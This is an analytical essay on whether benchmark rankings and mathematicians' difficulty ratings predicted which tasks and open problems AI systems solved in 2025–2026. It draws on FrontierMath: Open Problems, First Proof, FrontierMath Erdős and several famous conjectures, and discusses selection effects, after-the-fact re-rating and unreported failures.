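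Seven benchmarks are too few to settle how stable such rankings are. A random order would typically give a correlation of about 0.3, positive or negative. At least 17 of the 21 pairs would have to agree for the correlation to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Many of the scores are close together. SWE-bench Pro, ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam were within 6 points of one another in 2025, and each pair that swaps places changes the correlation by almost 0.1. The 2026 score for SWE-bench Pro dates from June, so a newer model may have done better.

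Scores near 100% are a poor guide to which benchmark is harder. On OpenAI's page, Astra scores 96.0% on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions from 2023, and 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, but hardly anyone would conclude that GPQA is harder. The last few points depend mostly on faulty questions and chance. It is safer to compare benchmarks by whether models have passed a fixed threshold. By September 2026, models had passed 90% on BrowseComp, ARC-AGI-2 and both parts of FrontierMath but not, on these figures, on the other three. The 2025 ranking correctly ordered 7 of the 12 possible pairs of one benchmark that had passed the threshold and one that had not.

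Revised problems could have created some of the reversals. In the extreme case where no model could match the answer key of a faulty FrontierMath problem, the 2025 scores on the sound problems alone would have been about 71% for Tiers 1–3 and 31% for Tier 4. Tiers 1–3 would move up to second place in the 2025 ranking, but the correlation would rise only to 0.14.

Changes in scaffolds are harder to allow for. The choice of scaffold alone moved Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points, more than the gap between second and fifth place in either column of the table. Most 2026 entries in AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a list of published scores, are for models with tools. For April 2026, it lists 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview with tools, while Lee gives 44.7% for Gemini 3.1, a leading model at the time. A ranking that mixes scores with and without tools reflects test conditions as much as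 difficulty.

### Tasks chosen because models failed them

Designers want a new benchmark to start with low scores, so many test candidate tasks on existing models and keep the ones the models fail. Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question only if several leading models of 2024 had failed it. In the Epoch AI podcast, Burnham suggests a similar approach for practical tasks. He says that if half a day's effort can't get an AI system to do something useful, that task can be made into a benchmark.

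When a benchmark keeps only the tasks that a model failed, part of its apparent difficulty is due to chance. Suppose a designer tries 400 tasks once each on a model that has a 50% chance of solving half of them and no chance of solving the rest. The model fails about 100 tasks of the first kind and all 200 of the second, and these 300 become the benchmark. The model scored zero on them in the trial, but if it tries again it will solve about 50, or 17%. A forecaster who compares the two scores will mistake the difference for rapid progress, although the model hasn't changed. Trying each task several times before accepting it would remove most of the effect.

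The same filter increases the proportion of faulty questions. Suppose 1,000 questions are submitted, 50 have a wrong answer in the key, and models can answer 80% of the rest. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190, but it keeps all 50 faulty ones because the models' correct answers don't match the key. The proportion of faulty questions rises from 5% of the submissions to 21% of the benchmark. Reviewers have found many ambiguous questions and wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam, which may be one reason its scores rose so little in 2026.

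A benchmark's first scores therefore depend heavily on which models the designers used to filter the questions and how long ago they did it. According to Lee, Humanity's Last Exam started at 13.4% in early 2025. If the organisers had filtered its questions with 2022 models, many more easy ones would have survived and the first score would have been higher, even with the same subject matter. So the 2025 ranking in the table partly reflects when each benchmark was made. Filtering also tends to keep questions that exploit weaknesses of the models used, such as poor memory for obscure facts, and a new method or tool may remove one of these weaknesses all at once.

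Designers can avoid the problem by grading tasks with a measure that does not depend on whether models fail. MirrorCode grades them by the size of the program the AI system has to rebuild, from small command-line tools to software of about 100,000 lines. When Adamczewski described the results, the largest program a system had definitely rebuilt had about 16,000 lines in its original version. The best systems could fairly reliably do nearly all the tasks below the hardest ones, so size had put the tasks in a usable order.

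## Open mathematical problems as a test of predicted difficulty

Open mathematical problems are a strict test of whether experts can judge difficulty in advance. Experts have to rate each problem before anyone has solved it, and an AI system can't have memorised the solution. In contrast, designers who grade ordinary benchmark tasks usually know the answers, and they may judge a task by the method they happened to use.

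Open mathematical problems are an imperfect test of predicted difficulty. Most of the steps in a solution may already be in the literature, even if nobody has combined them. Some problems may also have no solution, and a system's failure to solve one of these is not evidence of how hard the problem is.

### Four tiers of notability

In early 2026, Epoch AI released a pilot version of FrontierMath: Open Problems, with 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose the problems, and a program checks any proposed solution. One problem asks for a polynomial whose roots have a particular set of symmetries, called M23. No known search can find such a polynomial, but checking a candidate is quick.

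By the end of July, the benchmark had 50 problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines the four tiers by who would care about a solution.

| Tier | What a solution would mean |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Progress on a question at least 10 years old that at least two independent teams have worked on |
| Solid result | Work that a strong researcher in the area would be happy to produce typically |
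| Major advance | News to the typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory |
| Breakthrough | News to the typical mathematician in any area, and a candidate for one of the year's best results |

In the pilot, contributors rated their own problems. For the full version, an editorial board of mathematicians (Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik) reviewed the submissions. When several tiers seemed plausible, Epoch AI chose the lower one to avoid downgrading a problem after someone had solved it.

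These tiers measure notability, not difficulty. An important problem may be easy for someone with the right idea, and a very hard one may interest only a few specialists. Epoch AI conflated the two in its launch post when it promised to show whether AI can solve problems "of a given difficulty and significance".

The pilot did include a separate measure of difficulty. Contributors guessed how long the mathematician best suited to each problem would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of solving it. The guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, but contributors warned that these guesses might be no better than noise.

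### Which tiers fell first

In spring 2026 the blog extrasmall0 counted 15 problems in the benchmark: four moderately interesting, five solid results, three major advances and three breakthroughs. The first problem that AI officially solved, in March, was a moderately interesting one about hypergraphs. If all 15 had been equally likely to be solved first, the chance of the first coming from this lowest tier would have been 27%, so this is weak evidence that the tiers predict which problems are solved first.

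On May 1, the official count of AI solutions was still no higher than one, according to the outcome of Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*. In August, Huang and colleagues solved the M23 problem, a major advance, with help from AI. The lower-rated of the hypergraph and M23 problems was solved first, but a random guess would have had a 50% chance of predicting that order.

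Counting solutions is also hard because Epoch AI relies on the solvers' own accounts to decide whether to credit humans or AI. One of the M23 solvers said it would be practically impossible to clearly separate the human and AI contributions. Another said that people had made some of the most important decisions. Epoch AI therefore listed the problem as solved by humans.

The next day it provisionally credited AI with solving a different problem, finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a grid of 668 rows and columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in half of their places. Three people and Claude had found it. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) quotes the team's description of the work as "weekend fun" and notes that the work also filled all the other gaps up to order 2,000.

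In September, Epoch AI added a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people solved by directing AI and would probably not have solved without it. It relabelled several problems and recommended counting them as solved by AI in analyses with only two categories. Under the August rule, the same problems would have counted as solved by humans.

In July, Epoch AI removed a problem from the top tier because its verifier could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. The problem was to find an algorithm that decides whether changing a single crossing can untie a knot, and it had been the pilot's example of a breakthrough.

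### The hypergraph problem

The hypergraph problem comes from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. Suppose a group of people sit on committees that may overlap, and everyone sits on at least one. Pick one or more of the committees and count the people who sit on exactly one of those picked. H(n) is the size of the largest group whose committees can be arranged so that this count never exceeds n. With three people and the committees {A, B} and {B, C}, the count is two whichever committees are picked, so H(2) is at least 3.

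Brian and Larson proved a lower bound for H(n) by building large arrangements from smaller ones. For n = 6, this lower bound is 13, although the true value is 14. They also proved an upper bound, which is about 39% above the lower one for very large n. The task was to raise the lower bound by a constant factor by writing a program that produces a suitable arrangement for any n.

Experts expected the problem to be hard before it was solved. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports a consensus that improving either bound would require "some kind of conceptual breakthrough". For n = 15, even an optimistic estimate was that a brute-force search would take about 10¹³⁸ years. The experts thought the lower bound would be easier to improve than the upper one, because their construction felt inefficient and a master's student had already improved it slightly. Brian rated the problem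 moderately interesting. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, he predicted that a solution would be publishable in a standard specialist journal and would probably raise new questions.

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price then obtained a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Brian confirmed it and called it exciting. He had wondered whether the same approach might work, but Epoch AI quotes him as saying "it seemed hard to work out". The solution removed the inefficiency in the old construction, and he planned to write it up for publication, much as he had predicted.

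Epoch AI next gave the problem to six other models, four times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the ordinary GPT-5.4 solved it twice, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking never solved it. If each of those three had had a 25% chance of solving it per attempt, all 12 attempts would have failed only about 3% of the time. Models from several companies therefore seem to have become able to solve the problem at nearly the same time, which suggests that its difficulty for AI, which the experts had overestimated, was fairly stable across companies.

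On July 31, Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark. It had decided "in hindsight" that the problem was not notable enough, and said this judgment did not depend on what the AI solution contained.

### Re-rating after the fact

The AI effect is people's tendency to stop seeing a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Similarly, revising ratings of a problem's difficulty or importance after a machine solves it can corrupt a record of predictions, even if each new rating is reasonable.

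Suppose mathematicians rate ten problems as minor and ten as major, and AI solves four of each, so the ratings did not predict which problems AI would solve. The mathematicians then decide that two of the solved major problems were minor after all. Under the revised ratings, AI has solved six of 12 minor problems (50%) and two of eight major ones (25%). An analyst who saw only the revised ratings would conclude that they predict what AI can solve.

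Removing a solved problem also distorts the record, and here it makes the tiers look less predictive. In spring 2026, AI had solved one of the four moderately interesting problems, the hypergraph problem. Removing it leaves none of three solved, and it was the only evidence that the lowest tier was solved first.

Epoch AI had a defensible reason for the removal. Its lowest tier requires a problem to be at least ten years old, and this one dated from 2019. But its list of changes shows only one other removal for lack of importance, in March, and that problem also had an AI-generated solution. Solutions draw attention to a problem, so curators may scrutinise solved problems more closely than unsolved ones. To avoid this bias, they would have to apply a new standard to every problem at once, or keep the original ratings for any test of the predictions.

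In its launch post, Epoch AI called the benchmark "essentially a preregistration" of how interesting the problems are. It also listed in advance circumstances that would make a solution less impressive, such as an overlooked earlier result or a huge computer search, which makes it easier to tell a planned caveat from an excuse. The page for the hypergraph problem still shows the original rating, so an outsider can undo the removal when scoring the tiers.

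### Direct estimates of difficulty

The First Proof project tests judgements of difficulty more directly, though its problems had already been solved. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses ten results that mathematicians had proved but not yet made public. The contributors described how hard each problem was before any formal testing. Four AI systems then attempted all ten, and expert referees graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them.

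Seven problems received at least one proof that needed no more than minor revisions. The table shows four of the ten.

| Problem | Contributors' estimate | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Discrete geometry | Fairly quick for a good graduate student who knew an earlier proof; otherwise perhaps years | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | Two weeks at a third of one person's working time | None |
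| Stochastic equations | Four to five weeks for a group | At least 1 |

The time human experts needed did not predict which of these problems AI systems would solve. The problem in metric geometry took the mathematician Larry Guth about three or four full working days, but no AI system made substantial progress on it. Running one system on it cost $951, more than on any other problem. The problem in stochastic equations took its contributors several times as long, yet an AI system solved it by a method that differed from theirs and impressed the referees.

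Similarity to published work seems to have mattered more. Richard Schwartz, who contributed the discrete geometry problem, had spent about four years on a related conjecture, and all three successful systems adapted his published proof. A referee thought that an expert who knew certain papers would need only a few hours to solve the computability problem. A good estimate of a problem's difficulty for AI would therefore have to account for the system's training on nearly all published work.

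These results apply to a filtered set of problems. Several models, each limited to 30 minutes, had already failed all ten in preliminary tests, and the organisers had dropped two others that were too close to existing results.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems of very uneven difficulty. Bloom, who catalogues them on a website, hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The obscure ones did tend to be solved first. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that many of the problems AI solved were ones mathematicians had forgotten, with solutions that were simple variations on well-known techniques.

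In August 2026, Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open for a new benchmark. He looked for those that seemed most difficult and interesting, and required that a human solution be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom call the choice very personal. Bloom roughly estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard before then.

An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Each model got one attempt per problem, under the $300 and 72-hour limits described earlier. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none.

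The researchers gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets, but these attempts don't count towards its score. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists every problem Astra solved.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
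| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 other problems and solved none of them. Its two-problem lead over the other models is unlikely to be luck, because it solved problems 74 and 126 every time. Its results also divide the 68 problems, which Bloom's selection had treated as one group, into two it could solve reliably, three it could solve sometimes, and dozens it did not solve. The results don't show how far beyond Astra's ability the unsolved problems were.

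Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, or 25%, by October 29. Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month. Comparing that 25% with the share solved among the 584 problems Bloom left out would test his judgement. If the shares were similar, he would have picked out interesting problems but not harder ones.

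Writing proofs in Lean also affects which problems look hard. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked an advanced result that the proof relied on. A problem may therefore stay unsolved on this benchmark because its solution takes a lot of work to formalise.

### Erdős's prizes as a rating

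Erdős offered money for many of his problems, and the amounts are at least partly ratings of difficulty, set decades before any AI system could attempt the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom describe his prizes as reflecting a problem's importance, its difficulty or both. The price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether AI could do it, but the clients, unlike Erdős, were not trying to judge difficulty.

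A few well-known cases fit the order of Erdős's prizes. He offered $500 for the unit distance problem, which AI solved in May 2026, and $500 for problem 1, which Astra solved in August. Problem 1 asks how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if every subset of them must have a different sum. In Epoch AI's attempts, Astra did not solve the sunflower conjecture about families of sets, worth $1,000, or a conjecture about long arithmetic progressions, worth $5,000.

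This is weak evidence, because two problems picked at random from these four would be the two with the smallest prizes one time in six. Bloom's list also includes many problems with no prize and leaves out some open problems with large prizes. A full test would need the solve dates of all the problems with prizes, and prize amounts adjusted for inflation, since Erdős set them over several decades.

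### What mathematicians expected

By the summer of 2026, AI had solved problems much more famous than most on the benchmarks. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra.

The benchmark's editors made predictions that summer in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*. Romik expected at least one dramatic new result within a year. He thought that for at least that year, AI's breakthroughs would have fairly short proofs and would mostly be counterexamples or rare mathematical objects. Bloom expected solutions to come in batches, as each new model brought new kinds of problem within reach, with long quiet periods in between. Litt expected AI to solve a run of mostly easy problems over the next months and years, followed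 by a lull.

Romik's order was right for a few months. The Hadamard matrix and the disproofs of Erdős problems 1 and 74 all fit it, although he could draw on examples from that spring. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that only 21% of the results were counterexamples. One general proof, 199 pages long, concerned the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the "nontrivial" zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers lie on a single line. The proof ruled out zeros in a quarter of the strip where they might have been.

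Even the order of the steps surprised experts. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who called this an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", the Riemann hypothesis. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Alpöge proved it on November 20 with internal Claude models. The local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, had been settled in October. P versus NP, which asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, was still open in early December.

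OpenAI's model seems to have done at least as well on famous open problems as on others. OpenAI's October results covered 90 of the top 500 in a ranking of open problems. If all 500 were among the roughly 4,000 problems the model attempted, it produced results on 18% of them and on 8% of the others. These results include partial solutions, and an AI produced the ranking, but the figures don't support the idea that AI solves minor problems before major ones.

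### Explanations for the surprises

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famously difficult open problem may need only a small change to existing methods. The unit distance disproof, for example, applied results from a distant part of number theory to combinatorics. As of July, Epoch AI judged that even AI's most impressive contributions had applied known techniques. If so, a problem's difficulty for AI depends heavily on whether the necessary results and techniques are already in the literature, and the person rating the problem may not know whether they are.

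OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten major mathematical problems in August. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable later solved one of them in an ordinary chat, according to a comment quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The comparison slightly favours these later attempts, since the user already knew that the problem had a solution. Still, the result suggests that some problems were open in August because nobody had given them to a capable model.

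Unequal human effort has a similar effect. Contributors to FrontierMath: Open Problems estimated how many mathematicians had seriously attempted each of their problems, and the estimates ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. Suppose that each serious attempt has a 10% chance of success on half of all problems and a 1% chance on the other half. The chance that an unsolved problem is one of the harder ones is then 57% after three failed attempts and 99% after 50. Being unsolved is good evidence of difficulty only for problems that many people have tried. Unequal effort can't explain every surprise, however, because mathematicians had worked on the unit distance problem and the Riemann hypothesis for decades.

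Unreported failures make AI's reach look wider than it is. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a lecture in which Terence Tao complained that people announce successes but not failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate. OpenAI's October release was unusual in stating how many problems were attempted, and its 372 results came from about 9% of them. Leech and colleagues contrast this with a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Noam Brown of OpenAI said after the August results that the company had tried other major problems without success. Forecasters need to know which problems AI failed to solve as much as which ones it solved, since ranking problems by difficulty depends on both.

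The cost of a solution is just as easy to understate if failed attempts are left out. OpenAI put the cost of its ten August results at $2,000, or $200 each, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000*. Epoch AI also published the cost of its failed attempts. Its 14 successful attempts on the Erdős problems cost about $4,600 in total, but all its attempts together cost over $220,000. For each of the five problems it solved, the cost was about $320 counting only the cheapest successful attempt, and about $44,000 counting all attempts.

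Leech and colleagues estimate that most of the October results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 each. The 199-page proof did not come from the standard procedure and probably cost much more. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the release to an internal model, so outsiders can't repeat the attempts. Unless spending is comparable across problems, an analyst can't tell whether a problem was solved early because it was easy or because a company spent more on it.

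Some problems may remain at the hard end of a difficulty ordering because they are impossible. A verifier can confirm that an object has the required properties but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the 50 problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems (5 to 20 problems) have no solution that its verifiers could accept. Epoch AI removed one problem in September because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed. The Erdős benchmark largely avoids this issue by accepting either a proof or a disproof, though a conjecture could in principle be impossible to settle within Lean's axioms.

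FrontierMath: Open Problems also excluded some of the most important problems because it required a checkable object. Romik noted that a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis would have met the benchmark's rules but a proof would not. Epoch AI left the hypothesis out because mathematicians generally believed it to be true, so a proof of it would not test any of the benchmark's difficulty ratings.
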